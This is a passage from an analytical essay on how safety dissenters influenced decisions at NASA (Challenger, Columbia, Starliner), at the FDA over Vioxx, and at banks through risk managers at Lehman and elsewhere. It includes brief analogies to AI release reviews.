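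The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers knowingly gambled, NASA could punish them and appoint more honest ones. But if they believed the rings were safe, replacing them would not help, because the new managers would inherit the same belief.

Vaughan's explanation fits the years before the accident better than the final night, when the engineers objected openly and Lund gave way to a displeased customer. The rules are also less clear than a finding of full compliance suggests. In 1985 NASA formally declared a problem with the boosters serious enough to stop a flight. Mulloy waived this launch constraint for six flights in a row. According to the Commission, Marshall had to report such constraints to the next level of management and did not. But NASA had cut back other reporting requirements in 1983, and the Commission admitted that there was little agreement about which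 document applied to which problem, so a manager could probably have followed one rule while breaking another.

### The readiness review

The flight readiness review should have alerted people outside Marshall to the problem. This four-level review was NASA's main shared artifact for launch decisions. Contractors first certified their equipment in writing, then managers at the NASA centres reviewed it, and the process ended with a meeting about two weeks before launch, chaired by the head of space flight at headquarters. Engineers had to defend their analyses against hostile questions, and senior managers could check that every known problem had an answer.

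Warnings about the O-rings lost detail as they moved up to NASA headquarters. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis, which concluded that low temperature made gas more likely to get past a ring. By the time the analysis reached headquarters, it was a single chart that listed the risk as acceptable and did not mention temperature. Staff on the booster project had also stopped classing erosion as an anomaly, so NASA's system for tracking anomalies did not record it. The review for Challenger produced several inches of paper, but the Commission found no mention of the O-rings in it. A release review at an AI developer could lose a warning in the same way.

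Vaughan says the review formally approved the practice of flying with damaged seals. Each level of the review relied on the level below for information, so repeated checks added confidence but no new evidence. She calls this structural secrecy because it can happen without anyone hiding anything.

The teleconference took place after the formal review, and its written result was a fax from Thiokol giving the reasons to launch. Marshall's director had heard about Thiokol's concern early in the evening, before the call, and at 5 the next morning Mulloy and another manager told him that the two sides had resolved it. The launch director, the shuttle programme manager and the head of space flight heard nothing about the concern. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. An official has every reason to say this after a disaster,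 but his testimony suggests that the engineers needed someone to take their objection two levels higher.

### The safety staff, before and after Columbia

NASA had a safety organisation in 1986, but it could not do this. The chief engineer, who was responsible for it, had a headquarters staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director of engineering, whose deputy was George Hardy.

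The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, was an outside body with more independence. The Commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked at the design of the booster joint. Its members visited too rarely to know which problems the engineers had stopped mentioning. The health physicists at Eastern, by contrast, visited often but had little independence from the people they visited.

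The Commission recommended a safety office with its own staff and direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters office whose head reported to the administrator, the agency's chief. But according to Vaughan, each NASA centre kept its own safety organisation, still funded by the activities it oversaw.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. A team of engineers tried to estimate the damage using a computer model based on much smaller pieces. They wanted a military satellite or telescope to photograph the wing.

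The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for such images, all unsuccessful. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked who required the pictures. She did not find out that the engineers assessing the damage wanted them, and she ended the effort. One request had gone through the engineering department instead of the mission's own channels, which made it look less urgent. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who had asked for images, drafted an angry email about the refusal but never sent it. Columbia broke up during its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

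The board found that engineers had once again had to prove a situation unsafe, and that they could not get the pictures they needed because they did not yet have proof. Managers also believed that nothing could be done about a damaged wing. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

Safety staff attended meetings during Columbia's 2003 mission, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) described them as passive. They depended on the shuttle programme for funding and could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. CAIB traced this pattern to the early 1960s, when the human space flight programme funded a reliability office that had disappeared from the organisation charts by 1963.

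The board's report supports Vaughan's theory, since the same pattern had returned with different managers. However, the report isn't independent confirmation, because Vaughan worked for the board and wrote one of the report's chapters (Vaughan, 2006, *NASA Revisited*).

### The technical authority

The board recommended an independent technical authority that would take over several powers the shuttle programme had been exercising over itself. The authority would set technical standards and have sole power to grant waivers from them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. These last two conditions concerned reporting lines and pay, which banks have also used to protect their risk managers.

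NASA first gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. In 2006 it moved much of the work into the engineering departments of its centres. Safety and medical staff also got separate lines of authority outside the programmes. A programme manager could no longer simply overrule a technical authority. Either side could take a disagreement up the hierarchy as far as the administrator, who had the final say.

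On a strict reading, the board's plan would have prevented any launch that the technical authority had not approved. NASA's version instead guaranteed that an objection would reach the top, where the person hearing it was also responsible for the shuttle's schedule and budget.

### A recorded no-go in 2006

In July 2005, a large piece of foam again broke off during the first shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. NASA removed the section of foam it came from but left some smaller foam wedges, called ice-frost ramps, that also worried engineers. At the readiness review for the next flight, STS-121, in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both registered a no-go because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch, and the shuttle took off on 4 July.

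Griffin argued that the foam endangered the shuttle more than the crew, because the astronauts could inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if it was damaged, wait on the International Space Station for a rescue. He also had a limited number of years to finish building the station before the shuttle retired. Although Scolese and O'Connor were no-go, they accepted that the crew could probably get home safely and did not try to block the flight once Griffin had decided.

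Information flowed much better than in 1986. The head of the agency heard the objection directly from Scolese and O'Connor, gave his reasons in public and took responsibility for the risk. But the review recorded their dissent without giving it any force, and by a strict test, they had no influence over the launch date.

STS-121 returned safely, but that is weak evidence that Griffin was right, just as 24 safe flights were weak evidence of the shuttle's safety in 1986. Feynman compared such reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Griffin may still have been right. A rule letting either official stop any launch would have protected the shuttle from foam, but it might also have left the station unfinished.

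### Starliner

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station for a visit of one to two weeks. Several thrusters failed as it approached, and it was leaking helium. Boeing argued that its tests showed the capsule could bring the crew home. NASA's engineers were not confident they could predict how the thrusters would behave on the way down.

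In August, NASA's leaders held a review and polled the agency's organisations, which supported returning the capsule empty. The astronauts stayed behind because nobody could show that the thrusters were safe. Thiokol's engineers had wanted NASA to apply the same standard to the O-rings. The capsule landed safely in September, after 93 days in space. The decision publicly embarrassed Boeing, and NASA took two other astronauts off the next SpaceX flight to make room for Wilmore and Williams, who spent about nine months in space.

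The cautious side had clearer influence on the Starliner decision than in the other NASA disputes described here, although the circumstances helped. The crew could wait safely and return in another company's capsule. NASA could also bring Starliner back without them, so it did not have to choose between taking the risk and abandoning the vehicle. In 1986, NASA could avoid the risk only by delaying the launch.

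NASA had been less cautious about the launch itself. Starliner thrusters had failed on an uncrewed test flight in 2022, and the agency knew about one helium leak before the astronauts took off. Ex Terra's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released* quotes Jared Isaacman, who later became NASA administrator, acknowledging that although Boeing built the spacecraft, "NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space".

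NASA published its investigation of the Starliner crewed flight test in February 2026. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026), the investigators blamed hardware failures, gaps in testing and cultural problems. Republic World's *Technical Difficulties Apparent* (2026) reported that they also found communication breakdowns and unprofessional conduct during the mission. During those months, NASA and Boeing were arguing about how to bring the crew home. The cautious side got its way, but the process did not make it easy to disagree.

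The report also classed the flight as a "Type A" mishap. Bloomberg's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) notes that Challenger and Columbia are in the same category, although nobody was hurt on the Starliner flight. NASA did not apply the label until about 20 months after the launch. The Columbia board had wanted an independent authority to decide what counts as an anomaly, because a problem that a programme classes as routine may never reach the people who could stop the next flight.

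## Drug reviewers and safety epidemiologists at the FDA

At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the office that approves a drug also decides what to do if it is later found to harm people. A second office monitors drugs after they go on sale, but for most of its history it could only advise the first. This arrangement became a scandal in 2004, when the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx and an FDA epidemiologist told the Senate that the drug had probably caused around 100,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths.

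### Two offices and two kinds of evidence

The approving office is the Office of New Drugs. The safety office was the Office of Drug Safety until 2006, when the FDA renamed it the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office studied how the two worked together. Their report, *Drug Safety* (2006), says that in 2005 the approving office had 715 staff and spent $110.6 million, while the safety office had 106 staff and spent $26.9 million.

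Physicians ran the approving office and relied mainly on randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug. The safety office's pharmacists and epidemiologists worked mostly with case reports, which doctors, patients and companies send in when something goes wrong. They also used observational studies, which compare people who happen to take a drug with people who don't.

Staff in the office that approves drugs often considered observational data "soft", according to *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), an Institute of Medicine review that the FDA commissioned after the Vioxx withdrawal. They had good reason to, because people who take a drug may already be sicker than people who don't, and case reports can't show how common a side effect is. But the safety staff also had good reasons to distrust trials, which are often short, leave out patients with other illnesses, and are too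 small to catch rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, there is a 61% chance that a trial in which 5,000 people take it will have no cases.

Heart attacks pose the opposite problem because they are common. Suppose a million people take a painkiller for a year, 1% of them would have had a heart attack anyway, and the drug raises that risk by half. There will be 15,000 heart attacks instead of 10,000, and no case report can show which 5,000 the drug caused. A trial could detect the increase, but it would need about 7,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of doing so at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 in each group, the chance would be about one in six.

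In 2001, staff in the safety office reviewed reports of heart problems among Vioxx users and concluded that they could not establish the cause, since many people with arthritis are old and would have a high rate of heart disease anyway.

### What the Vioxx studies found

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 after a fast six-month review, because it seemed to cause fewer stomach ulcers than older painkillers. In *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D* (2004), the deputy director of the office that approved the drug told the Senate that pre-approval data on about 5,000 patients had shown no increase in heart attacks or strokes. David Graham, an associate director of the safety office, disagreed at the same hearing. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, he cited a pre-approval Merck trial that had found a large increase in heart attacks, although he did not say how many heart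 attacks that finding was based on.

| Study | Type of evidence | Risk of heart attack with Vioxx |
|---|---|---|
| Study 090, before approval | Merck trial | Nearly 7 times as high, at a low dose |
| VIGOR, 2000 | Merck trial against the painkiller naproxen | 5 times as high, at a high dose |
| Kaiser study, August 2004 | Patient records, compared with the painkiller Celebrex | 3.7 times as high at a high dose, 1.5 times at a low dose (includes sudden cardiac death) |
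| Colon polyp trial, September 2004 | Merck trial against placebo | Higher risk of heart problems and stroke from month 18 |

VIGOR had about 8,000 patients, all with rheumatoid arthritis. It had no placebo group, because untreated patients would have been in too much pain to stay in the trial. Without a placebo group, people could disagree about what the fivefold difference meant. Merck said Vioxx was safe and naproxen protected the heart. For this to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, which is far more than aspirin does. Graham cited a later study that found that naproxen had no effect on heart attacks.

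The FDA changed the label in April 2002, about 18 months after the results came out. It had no explicit power to order new wording, so it had to negotiate. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the agency wanted a warning about the heart risk, but after industry objections and more than a year of talks, the information went into the less prominent "precautions" section. The new label also advised against long-term use of the high dose. Graham said the label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed that dose.

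### Graham's study and the argument over it

After VIGOR, Graham worked with Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health provider, to look for the same effect in ordinary patients. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study covered 1.39 million patient records, including 26,748 people who took Vioxx and 40,405 who took Celebrex.

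From these results, Graham and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. Graham considered this estimate very conservative. Using the risks from two of Merck's trials instead, he put the number at 88,000 to 139,000. He thought 30–40% of those affected had died, or roughly 26,000 to 56,000 people.

The higher range is less certain than it seems because one of the two trials was VIGOR, which tested a high dose against naproxen in patients with one particular disease. The lower figure could be too low because it compares Vioxx with Celebrex, which would miss any harm that both drugs caused. By either estimate, the total harm was large because so many people took Vioxx.

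In August 2004, Graham showed his managers a poster he planned to present at a conference in France. It concluded that nobody should prescribe or use high-dose Vioxx. He testified that his managers pressed him to change the conclusion and threatened to keep him from presenting. By his account, the head of the approving office wrote in an email that the conclusion should change because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. If that is accurate, the office was judging the evidence by the agency's existing policy when it should have been reviewing the policy in light of the evidence.

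Kweder described an ordinary scientific review. She said colleagues in both offices had questioned the study's design and statistics and thought the data did not support a recommendation never to use the high dose. In her account, Graham then revised his conclusions voluntarily. The two accounts are compatible on most of the facts and differ mainly on whether someone in Graham's position could have refused to make the changes.

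The argument became more hostile in October. *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job*, a California Healthline article citing the Washington Post, reports that FDA managers anonymously phoned a whistleblower protection group to try to discredit the researcher.

His own office did not back him either. According to Graham, one of its senior managers called the study "a scientific rumor" at a meeting on 22 September. Eight days later Merck withdrew Vioxx, because the polyp trial had shown that it carried a higher risk than placebo.

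Kweder credited the withdrawal to the FDA's "vigilance in requiring these long-term outcome trials". This overstates the agency's role. As she explained in the same statement, Merck had started the trials to find new uses for Vioxx, and the FDA's contribution was to insist on careful monitoring of patients' hearts. Her claim that a placebo-controlled trial was the best way to settle the question is better supported. Graham's study suggested the right answer, but it did not cause the withdrawal, so by a strict test he had no influence on it.

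### Who had to prove what

Before a drug is approved, the company must show that it works, usually with 95% certainty. Graham complained that the approving office demanded the same certainty from anyone who said that an approved drug was dangerous, so drugs stayed on the market when the evidence of harm was less certain. He compared this to refusing to take an umbrella until the chance of rain reached 95%.

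The comparison is loose, because a statistical test doesn't give the probability that a drug is dangerous. But Graham was right about the effect of the rule. In the painkiller example, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group would miss the harm about five times in six, and anyone who read the result as proof of safety would be wrong. Thiokol's engineers faced much the same demand the night before the Challenger launch.

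### An office that could only advise

GAO found that the safety office worked as a consultant. The office wrote about 600 safety reviews in 2004. The approving office had requested 71% of them, and the safety office's own staff had initiated 7%. Safety staff often heard nothing back, and several said that their reviews fell into a "black hole". The safety office had not kept track of its 2004 safety recommendations, so it could not give GAO a summary of them. It had also had eight directors in ten years.

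The approving office also controlled the agenda of most meetings with the FDA's outside advisers. In 2002 safety staff recommended withdrawing Arava, an arthritis drug, because of liver failure. The approving office disagreed and set up a panel with managers from both offices. The panel judged that Arava was the likely cause in only 2 of 16 cases. When outside advisers met in 2003, the approving office presented its analysis and did not let the safety staff present theirs. The advisers voted unanimously that Arava's benefits outweighed its risks. They may well have been right, and the safety office's director also rejected the staff's recommendation. But the vote would be better evidence if the advisers had heard from the safety staff who disagreed.

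A year later, the FDA stopped a safety epidemiologist from presenting his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The approving office thought the analysis was too preliminary. The office's director later told GAO that stopping the presentation had been a mistake.

The approving office did sometimes follow the safety office's advice. In March 2004 the safety staff asked for a boxed warning, the most serious kind, on the painkiller Bextra, which had a rate of severe skin reactions 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs. The approving office agreed about five months later, after asking for another analysis. GAO chose only four drugs to study in detail, so its findings don't establish how often the offices disagreed. The FDA replied that the offices cooperated in the vast majority of cases and were "equal partners". GAO kept calling the safety office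 a "consultant" because only the approving office could make decisions.

The Institute of Medicine's committee spoke confidentially to more than 30 FDA staff and came to a similar view, writing of the "subservience of the safety function". Some managers told the committee that the safety staff lacked training and analytical skill, and that the trouble between the offices was only a squabble. The committee took seriously one criticism of the safety staff, that they saw too little of a drug's benefits to judge its risks well. It recommended putting a safety officer on every review team and giving both offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. Some critics wanted a separate safety centre, but the committee preferred to combine the two kinds of expertise.

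### The 2007 law and the equal voice

In September 2007 Congress gave the FDA three powers that it had mostly lacked during the Vioxx affair. The agency could now require companies to change a label when new safety information emerged, to carry out studies or trials after approval, and to follow a risk plan called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy. Congress strengthened the agency against drug companies but did not settle which office within it would use the new powers.

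The FDA dealt with that question in June 2008 with a *Memorandum of Agreement*, signed by the heads of both offices. The offices' views were to have "equal weight" in resolving significant safety issues. The safety office would take the lead on observational studies and on checking brand names, since doctors and pharmacists can mix up drugs with similar names. Its director, Gerald Dal Pan, said it would have "an equal voice" (In Vivo Blog, 2008). Citeline's *Separate But Equal* describes drug companies worrying that approvals would become less friendly.

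The agreement did not create joint authority or change who could approve a drug or withdraw its approval. If the two directors could not agree, the head of the FDA's drug centre would decide. That person was responsible for both approvals and safety, much as NASA's administrator was responsible for both the shuttle's schedule and its risks.

### Whether the safety staff gained influence

GAO's *Drug Safety* (2009) urged the FDA to set a timetable for transferring more authority to the safety office. The FDA agreed that this was desirable, but said in 2012 that later events had made the recommendation obsolete, and GAO closed it as "Not Implemented". By then the safety office could sign decisions on brand names, had a bigger role in warning the public, and was leading the use of Sentinel, a new system for finding drug risks in electronic health data.

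The epidemiology unit's formal role has changed less. In its staff manual, the FDA (2018) still gave the unit the job of working with other offices to "recommend appropriate actions". A November 2025 review, *Discrepancies in regulations in post-marketing safety surveillance of drug-device combination products*, likewise describes the safety office as assessing risks and passing its findings to the approval authorities.

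The best count of internal disputes comes from MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*. They read the FDA's published files on all 174 new drugs it approved from 2011 to 2015 and found at least one recorded disagreement in 42 of them (24%). Twelve files contained a disagreement over whether to approve the drug. Safety reviewers accounted for 12 of the 155 instances of disagreement, but only one of those was about approval. The other 11 were mostly about which patients should get the drug and under what conditions.

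Safety reviewers lost that one dispute over approval, but this is weak evidence about their influence, because the FDA does not publish files on drugs it rejects. Any objection that kept a drug off the market would be missing from the published files. In 11 of the 12 disputes over approval, the FDA attached a required study or a risk plan to the approval. The objections may have led to those conditions, or the FDA may have planned them anyway. The count also covers only approvals, and the safety office does most of its work after a drug is approved.

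Safety staff may also have fewer chances to make their case in public. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the number of meetings with outside advisers fell by more than half between 2010 and 2021, although the FDA usually followed the advisers' votes, including on safety. On this evidence, the safety office has gained better data and a more secure role in discussions, but it is hard to show that the office changes more decisions than before.

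### The cost of delay

Keeping a good drug off the market also kills people. If a drug would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, a nine-month delay leads to 1,500 deaths, but nobody can name the people who died, while patients harmed by an approved drug are much easier to identify. Critics of the FDA, including drug companies, have argued that this makes the agency too cautious, because Congress holds hearings about bad drugs the agency approved but seldom about good drugs it held back. The most effective case for speed came from AIDS patients who campaigned for earlier access to treatment.

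Congress responded in 1992 with a law under which companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review deadlines. The agency aimed to review 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of the rest within a year, a limit later cut to ten months. Until 2002, it could not spend the fees on monitoring drugs after approval. The Institute of Medicine thought this had led the FDA to put too much emphasis on speed. In a 2003 government survey of FDA drug reviewers, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations.

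It is less clear whether faster reviews let more dangerous drugs through. The share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons rose from 1.56% in 1993–1996 to 5.34% in 1997–2000. But there were only 15 withdrawals between 1985 and 2000, so a few drugs could account for the change. Other researchers found no significant difference from before the 1992 law.

The FDA weighs the two risks drug by drug, considering how serious the disease is, how well the drug works and what else patients could take. GAO criticised the lack of fixed criteria for acting on safety problems, which left much to individual reviewers' judgment. Still, a single threshold would suit few drugs, because a risk that is unacceptable in a painkiller with several substitutes may be worth taking in a drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment.

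For some serious diseases, the FDA approves a drug early on condition that the company finishes studying it afterwards. This compromise makes sense only if the studies take place. GAO cited an estimate that companies completed 24% of the follow-up studies they had agreed to between 1991 and 2003. A 2007 law let the FDA fine companies that failed to complete them, but *Transnational pharmacogovernance* reported in 2018 that the agency had never done so.

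## Risk managers and traders in banks

A bank's traders make money by taking risks, and its risk managers try to keep the possible losses small enough for the bank to survive. The FDA's two offices trusted different kinds of evidence and had no common scale for comparing them. In the 1990s, banks adopted a common scale called value at risk, which traders, risk managers and directors could all use. Value at risk made risk much easier to discuss, but some of the banks that relied most on such measures still lost heavily in the financial crisis of 2007–2009.

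### One number for a day's losses

Value at risk is a loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. Suppose a bank calculates what a trading desk's current investments would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. If the sixth-largest loss is $10 million, the desk would have lost more than that on 5 of the 500 days, or 1%, so its one-day value at risk at 99% confidence is $10 million. If the future resembles those 500 days, the desk should lose more than $10 million on two or three days a year.

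The figure is in dollars whatever a desk trades, so a director who knows nothing about currency options can still compare the currency desk with the bond desk. A trader can treat the figure as an allowance, and a risk manager can treat it as a limit to check every evening. Banks later extended the idea to "economic capital", an estimate of the largest likely loss, often over a year, from all the risks the bank can measure, including bad loans. *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (Mikes, 2011) describes an investment bank whose board approved an economic capital limit for each division every year.

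But value at risk doesn't show how bad the worst days are. These two hypothetical desks have the same value at risk:

| | Five worst losses in 500 days ($ million) | Value at risk ($ million) | Average of the five ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk A | 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 | 10 | 13 |
| Desk B | 11, 20, 60, 150, 400 | 10 | 128 |

If desk B's investments pay slightly more on ordinary days, a trader with a profit-based bonus and a value-at-risk limit has good reason to prefer them. The average in the last column, known as expected shortfall, would show the difference, but it can't solve the other problems. Data from 500 calm days contain little information about a crash, and an investment that rarely trades has no daily price to put into the calculation. Banks also count on gains at one desk to offset losses at another, and risk staff at one of the banks Mikes studied had found that this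 offset shrinks in a crisis.

### Measurers and sceptics

Mikes studied seven banks between 2001 and 2010, with 75 interviews at two of them and 53 at the other five. At four banks, risk managers wanted to measure as much as they could. At the other three, they used models as rough indicators and relied more on experience. Mikes calls these attitudes quantitative enthusiasm and quantitative scepticism.

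The enthusiasts at "Fraser Bank" (all the names are pseudonyms) built economic capital into pay, so that managers earned more for profits made with less risk. This gave the enthusiasts influence, but they had to fight for it. When the economic capital team proposed a new method, the fastest-growing and most profitable unit objected to how much capital it would have to hold. It attacked the method as idiosyncratic and accused the team's head of a vendetta. After two years of argument, he and his team left the bank.

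His successor came from the unit that had defeated him, and brought the most powerful units into a steering group. The method they agreed on raised capital charges for every division but made no radical change for any one of them. The risk managers kept their influence over pay by accepting a measure that the units found tolerable. They had little part in strategic decisions because they had defined their job as dealing with risks they could quantify.

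At "Goethebank", the chief risk officer had only about 30 staff at headquarters but set the agenda of the board's monthly risk committee. He and his senior colleagues were sceptical of risk models and reported on the most dangerous things they thought could happen, whether or not they could measure them. They had a say in strategy, but their approach meant that a correct warning from their own models got little attention. In 2002, the bank's economic capital team noticed that the insurance division's shares were becoming riskier, but managers acted only after the losses appeared in the accounts. The head of the team then proposed judging performance by economic capital, but withdrew the idea after the strategy department resisted, and left.

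"Bank E" gave its risk officers stop authority over individual loans, since no large deal could go ahead without their signature. The deputy chief risk officer refused to lend to a sugar company with healthy accounts because its business depended on government subsidies, and colleagues grumbled. The subsidies later ended and the company failed, but the officer recalled that "nobody gave me a high five". This meets a strict test of influence because the bank gave up a deal that looked profitable. However, the only account comes from the officer whose judgment proved right.

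Two of the enthusiasts' banks lost a lot of money in the crisis. A risk director at one of them said of the decisions behind the losses, "I'm not the person who made those calls". Because the risk staff had kept out of strategy, they avoided blame for the losses but also had no part in preventing them.

Risk managers who rely on measurement can also gain influence. The chief risk officer of "Bank C", an enthusiast for measurement, sat on the bank's executive board. During the crisis he wanted a list every morning of the nine positions that could each cost the bank half a billion in a quarter. He accepted that the figures might be wrong, because verified ones would have come months too late. By 2010 many people saw him as a possible chief executive.

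*Risk Management at Crunch Time* reports Mikes's survey of 15 large banks. Of the eight chief risk officers most involved in strategy, four were enthusiastic about quantitative risk models and four were sceptical of them. About two-thirds of the eight reported directly to the chief executive. The survey dates from 2006–07 and relies on what risk officers said about their own involvement, so it can't show whether their advice prevented losses.

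Even when risk managers are listened to, their influence may not last. A senior risk officer at "Bank D" described "condition creep", in which loans that were unacceptable two years earlier become normal during a boom. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, but at the bank the people accepting the risk also earned bonuses from it.

### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, had about 450 risk management staff and went bankrupt on 15 September 2008. The court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to examine the collapse. In *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner*, Valukas (2010) told Congress that Lehman's models calculated its risks accurately and showed that it was exceeding its limits, and that its managers responded by changing the limits.

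Lehman's most important risk limit was its "risk appetite" limit, based on how much the bank could lose in a year and still make an acceptable profit. In 2006 Lehman began keeping more property investments and company loans that it would previously have sold on. Madelyn Antoncic, the chief risk officer, argued for raising the firm-wide limit from $2.3 billion to $2.6 or $2.7 billion. Lehman raised it to $3.3 billion, and partly justified this by changing how it calculated the limit. By December 2007 the limit was $4.0 billion.

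In May 2007 Lehman committed to its largest single investment, in the property company Archstone. According to Valukas, it was clear beforehand that the deal would break the risk limits. Lehman left a $2.3 billion part of it out of its risk figures until August. It also left commercial property out of its stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a crash. In 2008 staff ran experimental tests that included the missing investments, but nobody showed the results to senior management. One test put the possible loss at $9.4 billion, of which $7.4 billion came from property and private equity.

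Antoncic's post was formally senior, and she belonged to the committee that was supposed to decide what to do when Lehman exceeded its firm-wide limit. But Valukas found that in 2006 and 2007 the risk function reported to the head of a business line, although regulations required it to be independent. David Goldfarb, whose job in 2006 covered both risk and investing the bank's own money, told colleagues that Lehman had been "pedal to the metal in growth mode".

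Antoncic also had trouble opposing a collection of deals when her colleagues judged them one at a time. She recalled warning that Lehman was making too many loans for company takeovers. The executive who chaired the committee that assessed the deals replied that he liked them all. She told him he could like one or another, but not all of them at once. Lehman had a limit on the size of any single transaction, but by July 2007 it had agreed to about 30 that exceeded the limit.

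Some of the people who ran the business objected too, including Michael Gelband, the head of the fixed income division, who thought several of the loans were too risky for what they would earn. His division carried all the risk of these loans but got credit for only half the income, and the investment bankers got the other half. Richard Fuld, the chief executive, therefore saw Gelband's concern as an "intramural P+L grab", an attempt to get a bigger share of the profits. Gelband may have had both motives, but the way Lehman divided the income made his warning easy to dismiss. Press reports later said that Lehman had removed both Gelband and Antoncic in 2007 for opposing its risky investments.

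Lehman had told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, that its firm-wide risk limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". In October 2007 the regulator's staff learned that Lehman was more than 20% over it. They asked whether the breach had been reported to the right people inside the bank, and did nothing else. Unlike at NASA in 1986, the warning reached top management. But nobody enforced the limit, and unlike some software companies' limits, it did not trigger an automatic halt.

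Valukas concluded that the managers' decisions gave no grounds for a legal claim, because the managers had expected the deals to make money. They had some reason for confidence, since Lehman had grown by investing during earlier downturns. Valukas also stressed that Lehman's failure had many causes, including a shortage of cash, so better limits might not have saved the bank.

### Do rank and pay make a difference?

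One bank's failure can't show whether a more powerful risk officer generally helps. The main statistical evidence comes from Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, which the *Journal of Finance* published the following year. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they collected six facts about each company:

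- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether they were among the five best-paid executives
- how their pay, excluding shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Ellul and Yerramilli then used a statistical method to combine these into one index, giving the most weight to the facts that tended to occur together. They compared the index with each bank's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the sample.

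| Comparison | Tail risk when the index is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| Between banks, 1995–2010 | 5.4% lower |
| Within the same bank over time, 1995–2010 | 13.2% lower |
| Between banks in the crisis, 2007–08 | 10.6% lower |

These are percentages of the average, so the largest effect would reduce a typical bad-day fall from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. The pattern held when Ellul and Yerramilli added ten investment banks, including Lehman, to the main sample.

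Banks with strong risk officers may be safer only because cautious banks choose strong risk officers. Comparing each bank with itself over time partly addresses this, because it removes the effect of any caution that stays constant. But a bank might become more cautious, and then both promote its risk officer and reduce its risks.

To address that, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without reflecting the bank's own change of mind. They used the average rise in the index among other banks of similar size between 1998 and 2000, when many banks strengthened their risk functions after a financial crisis in Russia and a change in American banking law. The part of a bank's later index that this average predicted was still associated with lower tail risk. This is useful evidence, but banks of similar size may have other things in common. The average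 was also a fairly weak predictor in the test covering 2001–2010, with a score of 9.24, while economists usually want at least 10.

Some of their other results support the objection. Banks that suffered most in 1998 had weaker risk functions in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very difficult to separate, and claim only that changes in caution can't account for the whole result.

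The findings are also less specific to the chief risk officer than they first appear. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's oversight, the lower tail risk in the crisis years seemed to come mainly from the board. When they compared each bank with itself over time, neither had a clear effect on its own. Pay was also hard to measure, because companies had to disclose it only for their five best-paid executives. For risk officers outside that group, they assumed a figure just below the fifth-highest.

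So the study is reasonable evidence that a risk department with standing in the bank and an attentive board reduce large losses, but weaker evidence that promoting one person would. Paying the risk manager highly could backfire if that pay depended on the same short-term profits as the traders' bonuses.

### Silicon Valley Bank

In 1994, 40% of the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, had none for about eight months in 2022, after its chief risk officer stepped down in April and before a successor started around the end of the year. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a loss from selling some of them, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and the bank failed on 10 March 2023.

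The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, concluded in an April 2023 review that the board and managers had failed to manage the bank's risks. It also blamed its own supervisors, who had not fully appreciated the bank's problems as it grew and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

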